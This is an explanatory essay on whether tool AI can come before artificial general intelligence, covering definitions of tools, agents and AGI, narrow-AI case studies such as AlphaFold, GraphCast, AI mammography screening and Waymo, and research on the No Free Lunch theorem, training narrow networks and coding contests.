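# Whether tool AI can be developed before artificial general intelligence, and whether human intelligence is already general

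## What do tool AI and general intelligence mean?

Tool AI gives people information or results and leaves the decisions and actions to them. A route planner, for example, displays a route, and the user does the driving. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Given the same request, an agent could book a car, make the payments, choose the turns and drive the passenger there.

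Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Some researchers think this is unnecessary because tools could supply most of what people want from AI. Others reply that the best tools now come from general models, and that tools tend to become agents. Much of this argument depends on what each side means by "tool" and "general", and writers use both words in more than one way.

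### Karnofsky's definition

The term "tool AI" comes from a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute worked on how to give a future AGI safe goals. One of Karnofsky's objections was that its staff assumed an AGI would be an agent.

His counterexample was Google Maps. As he describes it, the software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. The program does not act to maximise any overall quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick the user into taking a particular road.

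Karnofsky then described the difference in two steps. A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D, and (2) summarises that calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well. An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) executes A. The two programs can be equally clever. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can build either one, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software allowed this. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. He forecast that tools would be the default form of AGI.

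In Karnofsky's definition, the data set D stays fixed. A tool does not gather the data it lacks, beyond perhaps a few simple lookups that its makers have judged safe. Instead, it reports what further data would help, and why. A route planner meets this condition easily, but scientific research fits it less well, since much of the work is finding out what is not yet in the data set. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong granted that tools work very well for getting from one town to the next, but thought an agent much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments.

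### A tool need not be narrow

Narrow AI does well in one domain and needs rebuilding or retraining before it can do anything unrelated. Google Maps is both narrow and a tool, which may be why people often confuse the two terms. But "narrow" describes how many kinds of task a system can do, while "tool" describes who acts on the result.

Karnofsky had a general system in mind, and he wrote of a "tool-AGI". He sketched such a program in a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) reproduces the sketch to criticise it. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action that scores best. Karnofsky wanted the prediction step to be as good as a human's, but on better hardware and with a data set larger than any human could process. Such a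 program would be very general. The wiki of the forum LessWrong likewise describes tool AI as generally referring to AGI.

Many later writers use "tool AI" to mean narrow systems, and some use it to mean a mixture of narrow and general ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, defines tool AI as a combination of narrow AI and general-purpose models of roughly human ability, under guaranteed control. (A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is trained on broad data and can be used for many unrelated tasks.) His examples include coding assistants, research tools and "competent but narrow and controllable agents". Karnofsky would not have called such agents tools, because they execute their own plans. Two people can therefore both favour tool AI while disagreeing about whether a tool may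 act, or whether it may contain a general model.

"Oracle" is a related term. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, although Google Maps seems to fit this definition. The oracles he had read about had goals, and people hoped either to confine them or to design their goals so that they would want to help. His tool had no goals. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an oracle may be either a tool without goals or an agent whose only permitted action is to answer, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of one of the book's chapters. A pocket calculator counts as a narrow oracle.

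The same summary separates whether a system pursues goals from how much say people keep over what it does, two things that the word "tool" tends to blend. The two usually go together, but one can imagine an unsupervised program that reads scientific papers day and night and writes popular science books, without optimising for any particular aim. It would have no goals, as Karnofsky required, but would leave people very little to decide.

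The meaning of "agent" is also unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, and the companies that sell agents stress different properties. OpenAI emphasises independence, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasises control, defining them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of software tools. Neither definition mentions maximising a parameter, which was central to Karnofsky's.

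We can treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy from 0 to 5, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. At level 0 a system can act only as its user dictates. At level 2 it handles a range of tasks while the user stands ready to take over, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. They grade a system's effect on the world separately. A financial program that recommends trades differs greatly from one that executes trades worth millions, but the first still affects the world through the people who follow its advice. A system with sweeping influence that works only through human intermediaries gets the same grade as one with moderate direct control over physical things. A tool can therefore have a large effect if people generally do what it suggests.

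### Intelligence, generality and autonomy

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. Autonomy is how independently it acts. Aguirre reserves the term "full" AGI for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts, and suggests that AGI should stand for "autonomous general intelligence". Four familiar kinds of system show that an AI can be strong in one property and weak in another.

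| System | Intelligence | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Above any human, at chess | Very low | Low when it suggests moves to a player; high, within the game, when it plays alone |
| Protein-structure predictor, such as AlphaFold | Very high, on one scientific problem | Very low | Very low: it returns a structure and stops |
| Chatbot | Uneven, from poor to expert depending on the task | High | Low: it answers and waits |
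| Software agent built on a language model | Much like the chatbot's | High | Medium to high: it plans, writes and runs code, and checks the result |

The chess engine has two entries for autonomy because the same program can be a tool or an agent. Karnofsky listed the engine Rybka among the programs that people can easily use as tools, but it becomes a very narrow agent when someone enters it in a tournament.

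The chatbot and the software agent may also run on the same model. The difference is mostly the software around it, which lets the agent search the web, run programs and take many steps before it reports back. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its surroundings and the tools it can use, and they profile a stand-alone chatbot separately from a model with tools. Generality is much harder to add afterwards. Added software won't make a chess engine predict the shapes of proteins, but a general model that answers questions today can start acting on its answers as soon as somebody gives it the tools.

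A system can be superhuman, broad, or fairly independent and still count as a tool in Aguirre's sense, as long as it does not combine all three properties at a high level and people's control over it keeps pace with its capability. This category includes much more than narrow AI.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary even more than definitions of tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems usable in nearly any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The definition in that book also required the system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

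The two versions differ over whether an AGI must *do* the tasks or be able to *learn* them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) classifies definitions of AGI by this difference and by scope, which can be all tasks, only the tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do.

Whether AGI is defined by doing or by learning affects the argument about tools. If AGI means doing a long list of tasks, a large enough collection of narrow programs might qualify, and nobody could say whether the tools had come before AGI or had become it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem, noting that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting such a definition without having what it was meant to capture. A definition that requires learning avoids this problem, but it is unclear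 what counts as learning. A chatbot that picks up a new task from a few examples in the user's message has learned something, in a sense, though it may have lost it by the next conversation.

Definitions of AGI also differ in how much ability they require, so a machine could meet one and fall well short of another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the ability closest to learning on the job. Aguirre's full AGI must match top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which he concedes no human could do.

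Superintelligence means AI that is more capable than AGI and far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. Aguirre's definition requires it to outperform the combined expertise of humanity, not just its best individuals.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether tool AI can be developed before AGI may be asking about timing, about sufficiency or about choice.

The question of timing is whether useful narrow systems arrived before any general one, which is a matter of history. The question of sufficiency is harder to judge. It is whether narrow systems could supply most of the benefits that people hope for from AGI, if nobody ever built an AGI. In his endorsement on the website of Aguirre's essay, Keep the Future Human, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that "we can get those enormous benefits without creating artificial general intelligence". But Aguirre's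 definition of tools includes general-purpose models, so someone could agree with Russell and still doubt that narrow systems would be enough. The question of choice is whether a society could decide to build the tools and stop short of AGI, as Aguirre wants governments to do by limiting computing power.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Chess engines beat world champions decades before chatbots could hold a conversation, but we can infer little from that about whether specialised programs can cure diseases. Even if tools are sufficient, companies might still build AGI because each fears that a rival will. A society might also manage to stop AGI development but give up substantial benefits by doing so.

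Whether tool AI is sufficient depends partly on how general human intelligence is, because people have to decide which tools to build, what to ask of them and how to combine their results. If people can learn to do this in any field that matters, they may supply the breadth that the tools lack. If human intelligence is specialised, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue in disagreement with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, people may miss some of what a general machine could find because no person would know which tool to build or what to ask it.

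## What have narrow systems done without general intelligence?

Narrow systems have predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, forecast the weather better than leading physics-based models on most measures, helped radiologists find more breast cancers, and driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Useful narrow AI therefore came before AGI. It is harder to say whether narrow AI is sufficient. That depends on what these systems needed to work and where they still fail.

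| System | What goes in | What comes out | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (proteins) | A protein's sequence of amino acids, plus similar sequences from other species | The position of each atom, with a confidence score for each part | About 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured |
| GraphCast (weather) | The state of the world's atmosphere now and six hours ago | Its state six hours from now | 39 years of past weather |
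| Screening software in the Swedish breast cancer trial | Breast X-rays (mammograms) | A risk score, with marks on suspicious areas | Mammograms from several countries |
| Waymo's driving software | Camera, laser and radar readings, and a detailed map | A path for the car to follow | Human driving, driverless driving and simulation |

The first three are tools, while Waymo's software, which drives the car itself, is a very narrow agent.

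### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and what it does in the body depends largely on that shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, while finding the order of the amino acids is easy. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to compute the shape from the order.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Its developer, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), entered it in CASP, a contest that uses proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. The organisers hand out the sequences and score each prediction against the measured structure. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers treat about 90 as comparable with a laboratory result.

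The program relies on comparing the same protein across many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so paired mutations suggest which parts of the chain lie close together.

By 2022 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory had published more than 200 million predicted protein structures. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a candidate drug will bind to its target. Its developers reported accuracy close to that of physics simulations that take about a thousand times as long.

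Other successors start with a desired property and design a protein that might have it. Chai-2, from the company Chai Discovery, designs antibodies that should bind to a chosen target. In 2025 its developers made and tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and found at least one that bound for half of the targets. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), James Manyika's interview with the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, LeCun calls design the next step after structure prediction and says the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized".

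People still do most of the work around these programs. Biologists have to decide which protein matters in a disease, make the molecule, and test it in cells, then animals, then patients. An antibody that binds its target may still be useless as a drug. AlphaFold is also less reliable for flexible parts of proteins and for proteins with few known relatives, which provide little evolutionary evidence.

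### Weather forecasting

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics for each cell on a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead uses a model trained on a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017. To forecast ten days ahead, it predicts six hours at a time for 40 steps, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

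GraphCast's developers tested it on weather from 2018, which was not in its training data. It was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. It produced a forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip. Forecasters estimate uncertainty by running many slightly different versions of a forecast, called an ensemble. GenCast, a 2024 DeepMind model that produces ensembles, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

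Weather services now use machine-learning models every day. ECMWF put its own learned model into regular operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July, and it runs both alongside its physics-based model. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with models built on GraphCast. NOAA said that a single 16-day forecast took 0.3% of the computing its conventional model needs, but that the first version predicted hurricane strength less accurately.

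Learned models have replaced only one stage of forecasting. Each forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which weather services work out from scattered satellite, balloon and ground station readings with the help of a physics-based model. ECMWF used the same method to reconstruct the past weather that GraphCast was trained on, so GraphCast depends on physics-based modelling for both its training data and its starting point. People still decide when to issue a warning.

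Learned weather models are weaker when the weather is unlike anything in their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model did better than GraphCast and several other learned models, which tended to underestimate the extremes, and by more the further the weather went past the old record. This is roughly what one would expect, since the equations of physics still hold in record-breaking weather, but a learned model has no examples of it to learn from.

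### Breast cancer screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether software could replace some of the second readings. They randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

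In the trial, breast screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rate of false alarms was the same, with 98.5% of women without cancer correctly cleared in both groups. The gain held across age groups and breast densities. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on an X-ray, the detection rate was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the number of X-ray readings by 44%.

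The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening misses and doctors find before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a reduction of 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the 18% upper end of the interval is just within that limit.

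A detection rate can rise without making anyone healthier if the software finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been better evidence of benefit. But the improvement in detection came from invasive cancers, not in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless cancers probably don't explain all of it.

The trial also had no group in which the software worked alone. At least one radiologist read every examination, and radiologists decided which women to call back. The result is good evidence that radiologists with this tool do at least as well as those without it, while doing less work, but the trial did not test whether the software alone is better than a radiologist.

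### Driverless cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software. One part combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate program checks the path before the car follows it.

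Engineers first train large versions of these models, then use them to train smaller versions that are fast enough to run in a car. The software does much of its practice in a simulator, where it is rewarded or penalized for its driving. A program called the Critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, and the engineers use the examples it finds for further training. People judge when a new version is ready for the road, and remote staff can provide guidance when a car's software has low confidence about what to do.

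By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and the method comes from peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

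The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Because people often fail to report crashes, Waymo adjusted the human figure upwards, while the IIHS removed Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. Their agreement is reassuring, although both relied on crash reports that companies send to the federal government and on Waymo's own mileage figures.

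The IIHS results varied by city. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Even a careful driver may have been unable to prevent many of the remaining crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

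Both comparisons use the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the cars have recently had the most trouble.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused its freeway service in other states too. This was the second such pause of the year, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May and told regulators in June that its cars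 had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It made changes and resumed the service, but its cars entered a closed work zone again in November.

Waymo called the latest episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that those on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions. People drive into work zones too, and we can't tell from a count of incidents whether Waymo's cars do it more often. But the repetition suggests a weakness. Construction zones differ and change from day to day, and cones and barriers can contradict both the painted lanes and the map. Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to California's freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

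### What the successes have in common

In all four cases, people chose the problem before training began. AlphaFold always takes a protein's sequence and predicts its shape, and GraphCast always takes weather data and predicts later weather.

The developers also had a great many examples, most of which other people had collected for other reasons. Laboratories had been adding protein structures to a public archive since 1971, and ECMWF had reconstructed decades of weather for climate research. Screening programmes already kept records of which women turned out to have cancer. A company trying to repeat AlphaFold's success in a field without such an archive would first have to build one, which could be much harder than building the model.

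Finally, there was a way to measure how wrong each answer was. Training adjusts a model many times to reduce its errors, which requires measuring them. For proteins, the measure is the distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. For weather, it can be the difference in degrees between the forecast and actual temperatures.

Driving fits this description least well, because there are many acceptable ways to drive down a street and no single correct answer to check against. Waymo makes up for this with its Critic and its simulator. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo stresses simulations in which the other cars react, because the traffic in a replayed trip can't respond if the software brakes or swerves. Chess and Go programs have the best simulators, since simulating these games requires only their rules, and the programs can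 play against themselves indefinitely.

The "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to, gives a theoretical reason to expect success to depend on such a close fit. It implies that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. A method does well on one class of problems because it makes assumptions that suit that class. AlphaFold's use of related sequences is one such assumption, which is very helpful for proteins but would be no use for predicting rain.

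### Where the approach fails

The failures on freeways and in record-breaking weather are similar because both systems had plenty of data about ordinary conditions and little about unusual ones. More data helps, but some events are rare enough that nobody will ever collect many examples, and in some fields even ordinary examples are scarce. For example, a doctor studying a disease with 200 known patients cannot train a model the way the mammography developers did.

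As a partial remedy, LeCun hopes developers can train a generic model on plentiful data from many sources, then adjust it with the few examples available for a particular experiment. If this works, the finished system might still do only one job, but it would start from a much broader model.

Open-ended tasks are different because nobody can list the relevant inputs in advance, and it may take years to find out whether an answer was right. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its patients recover more slowly than those at another hospital. The answer might lie in the staffing, the drugs, the building or the way each hospital counts recoveries. Narrow systems can help with pieces of the task, such as predicting which patients will develop an infection, but somebody first has to suspect that infections are slowing recovery.

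LeCun says that much of science consists of choosing a good representation of a problem, and his example is the planets that seem to move backwards in the sky. For centuries, astronomers predicted this motion with complicated rules. It became easy to understand once they treated the Earth as another planet going round the Sun, because the Earth sometimes overtakes the others. A program trained to predict where planets will appear could be extremely accurate without anyone arriving at that idea. With AlphaFold and GraphCast, people had already decided what to predict and what information to use.

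Narrow systems can solve major problems, such as predicting protein shapes, which was one of the best-known problems in biology. But biologists had stated the problem clearly and agreed on a test for it decades before a machine solved it.

### Do any of them contain a general-purpose model?

AlphaFold and GraphCast are narrow systems. Their developers trained AlphaFold on molecular data and GraphCast on weather data, and neither can hold a conversation or answer questions about anything else. The mammography software is also narrow, since it is an image-analysis program trained on mammograms.

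Waymo's system now draws on general-purpose models in two places. The first is the driving software. Alongside the part that handles the sensors, Waymo has added a model that interprets images and language, trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini to apply Gemini's broad knowledge in rare situations. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lanes may still be clear, and a system that looks only for obstacles might drive on. The added model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

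This model gives "hints" to the faster part of the system rather than steering the car itself because, according to Waymo, such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little awareness of space. The company is also wary of relying on a single large model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, or confidently produce false information. A car can't retry after such a mistake the way a chatbot's user can.

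The second place is the simulator, the latest version of which Waymo (2026) built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes. A simulator trained only on Waymo's own trips would be limited to what its cars had encountered. Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied set of videos, so Waymo's engineers can simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road and see how the driving software responds.

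In both places, Waymo is using general models to deal with rare events, for which it has the least data of its own. The company described the Gemini-trained component almost a year before the November freeway incidents, so the component has evidently not solved the problem of construction zones. The component also wasn't necessary for driverless cars, since Waymo's service opened three years before Google released Gemini. It is hard to tell how much it has improved their safety, because the published crash rates don't separate cars that use it from cars that don't.

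## Do the best specialised systems need a general model behind them?

Whether the best specialised systems need a general model depends on the task. The best weather models learned only from weather data, while the best coding systems of 2026 began as general-purpose models. This affects whether tools can come before AGI, because if developers can make some narrow tools only by first building something general, a society that refuses to build anything general will have to do without those tools.

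### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue, under the heading "Why Specialization Wins", that AI research should aim at specialised systems. They begin with biology, where a species that can survive in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the best combination for any one. Companies face similar pressure from competition, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect users to neglect AI systems that are too costly or inaccurate in the domains they care about.

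Their mathematical argument rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation in 1997. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the version for learning. If we average over all possible problems of some type, counting each equally, all algorithms perform equally well.

Suppose, for example, that each input is a string of three bits (ones and zeros) and has a label of 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for labelling them. A program sees the labels of seven inputs and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 rules fit those seven labels, and they disagree about the eighth, so any guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Over all 256 rules, a program that looks for patterns gets half of its guesses right, and so does a program that always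 guesses 1.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AGI good at every computable task is impossible. They also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among its tasks, each task's share shrinks toward zero as the number of tasks grows.

Tasks can also interfere with one another. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, called weights. If one task needs a larger value for some weight and another needs a smaller one, the adjustments partly cancel, and a network that learns both tasks may do worse than two separate networks would. Researchers call this negative transfer. Some large models reduce the problem by using only some of their weights for each query. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an acknowledgement that even general models work best by specialising internally.

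### Why the theorem settles little

The weak point is the phrase "all possible problems". Imagine a doctor who wants to predict an illness from 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of answers, so a rule for predicting the illness is a table with about a million entries. Nearly all such tables are as patternless as a million coin tosses. Programs more than 100 bits shorter than the table could reproduce fewer than one in 10^30 of them, because there are too few programs that short.

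A real illness probably follows a much simpler rule, such as a higher risk for smokers over 60. The theorem gives that rule the same weight as each patternless table, so its average is almost entirely determined by problems that nobody could learn to solve or needs to solve.

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* uses this measure to give simple rules more weight than complicated ones, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others. An ideal learner of this kind would do very well on all structured problems, although no computer could run it exactly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues, more practically, that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks happen to suit it.

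The theorem also applies within a specialism. AlphaFold would do no better than guessing if its performance were averaged over every conceivable rule for getting from amino acid sequences to protein shapes. Every learner needs assumptions, but the theorem doesn't limit how wide a field one set of assumptions can cover.

The argument from limited resources assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others, but a student who spends a year on algebra may learn physics faster afterwards. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The parts of an internally specialised model still learn together from broad data, so such models give little reason to train narrow ones separately. Researchers have to test whether breadth helps or hurts a particular skill.

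### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran such a test in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They would like narrow AI to succeed because they think it could be cheaper, easier to verify and perhaps safer. But they observe that the best models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and they wanted to find out whether a narrow system can be strong without that breadth.

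Their test used parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (1 for odd, 0 for even). Each input had 64 task bits, from which the researchers had chosen four separate groups of four. The network had to learn from examples which bits belonged to which group. Four more "control" bits indicated which groups counted. In an atomic subtask, one control bit was on, and the right answer was the parity of its group. In a composite subtask, all four control bits were on, and the right answer was the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

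Here is one example of the composite subtask:

| Group | Bits | Number of ones | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1011 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0110 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1111 | 4 | 0 |
| All 16 bits | | 10 | 0 |

We can count all the ones, get ten, and answer "even". Or we can take the four group parities (1, 0, 1 and 0) and find the parity of those. They contain two ones, so the answer is again "even". The two methods always give the same answer, so a network that can already compute the four small parities only has to learn one more four-bit parity, which takes those four as input.

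Learning is much harder for a network trained only on the composite subtask. Changing any one of the 16 bits reverses the answer, so a guess based on only 15 of them is no better than chance. Training works by following small improvements, and here there are almost none. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic subtasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite subtask within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite subtask alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

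These networks had two hidden layers (layers of artificial neurons between the input and the output). Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded, and those took much longer. This fits the idea that the first hidden layer computes the group parities and the second combines them. That may not be the whole explanation, since broad training also helped the networks with one hidden layer.

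The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

The extra tasks in this experiment were also all components of the target task. The equivalent for a coding model would be practising loops and sorting before writing whole programs, which would not require training on unrelated subjects such as Roman history. But Michaud and colleagues knew the components because they had invented the task. Nobody has a full list of what a programmer must understand to turn a customer's vague request into working software, so training on very broad data may be the only practical way to cover it.

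### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If a network needs breadth only while it is learning, developers could train a general model first and narrow it afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, pruning and distillation. Pruning removes neurons or other parts of the network that contribute little to the desired skill. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to copy the large one's outputs, including the probability it gives to each possible answer.

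Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is so, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then pruned them to keep only one. The networks often retained some ability on the other family. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the skill they wanted, a little retraining brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back depended heavily on the random numbers each network started from.

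Skills become entangled like this because training rewards correct answers whether or not different skills are kept in different neurons. According to one hypothesis, networks also have to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

The researchers found a partial remedy, which was to train the network further on the wanted task with a penalty for the overall strength of each neuron's connections (the square root of the sum of the squares of its weights). This training shrinks the weights of any neuron that contributes too little to offset its penalty. The researchers could then prune the parity networks more heavily, and could not bring the unwanted skill back.

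They then compared pruning and distillation on more natural problems. The first narrow task was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a network trained on all ten digits worked better than distilling it or training a small network from scratch. Pruning also produced smaller networks, while the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

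In the second comparison, the narrow task was to predict the next piece of text in Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. For the same size and amount of training data, the pruned model did better than one trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger Llama model. Surprisingly, after retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that this method could find.

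The Python comparison counts only the new data, not the data Meta used to train the general model. Pruning therefore takes less training if a general model already exists, but it may take a great deal if one has to be trained first. Michaud and colleagues did not check what else their pruned digit and language models could still do. A small model that is good at Python may have kept other abilities, which matters if it was narrowed for safety.

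Whether anyone can make narrow versions of the strongest models depends on what makes those models general. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer just the few that a tool needs. If its intelligence comes mostly from a single unified algorithm, a narrow tool as strong as the general model would need that algorithm too, and it is hard to see how it would stay narrow.

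### Coding contests

Programming contests allow a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general systems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the company's own systems at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where contestants attempt six problems worth 100 points each.

For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI had built a specialised system called o1-ioi by giving o1, a general reasoning model, extra training on programming and designing a procedure for choosing among its answers. The procedure divided each problem into its separately scored parts and generated 10,000 programs for each part. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants have.

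OpenAI then ran o3, a later general model, on the same problems with almost none of this. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and the engineers submitted the 50 that took the most computation to write. They also estimated each system's rating on the contest website CodeForces.

| System | IOI 2024 score, out of 600 | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1, general | Not reported | 1673 |
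| o1-ioi, specialised | 213 | 2214 |
| o3, general | 395.64 | 2724 |

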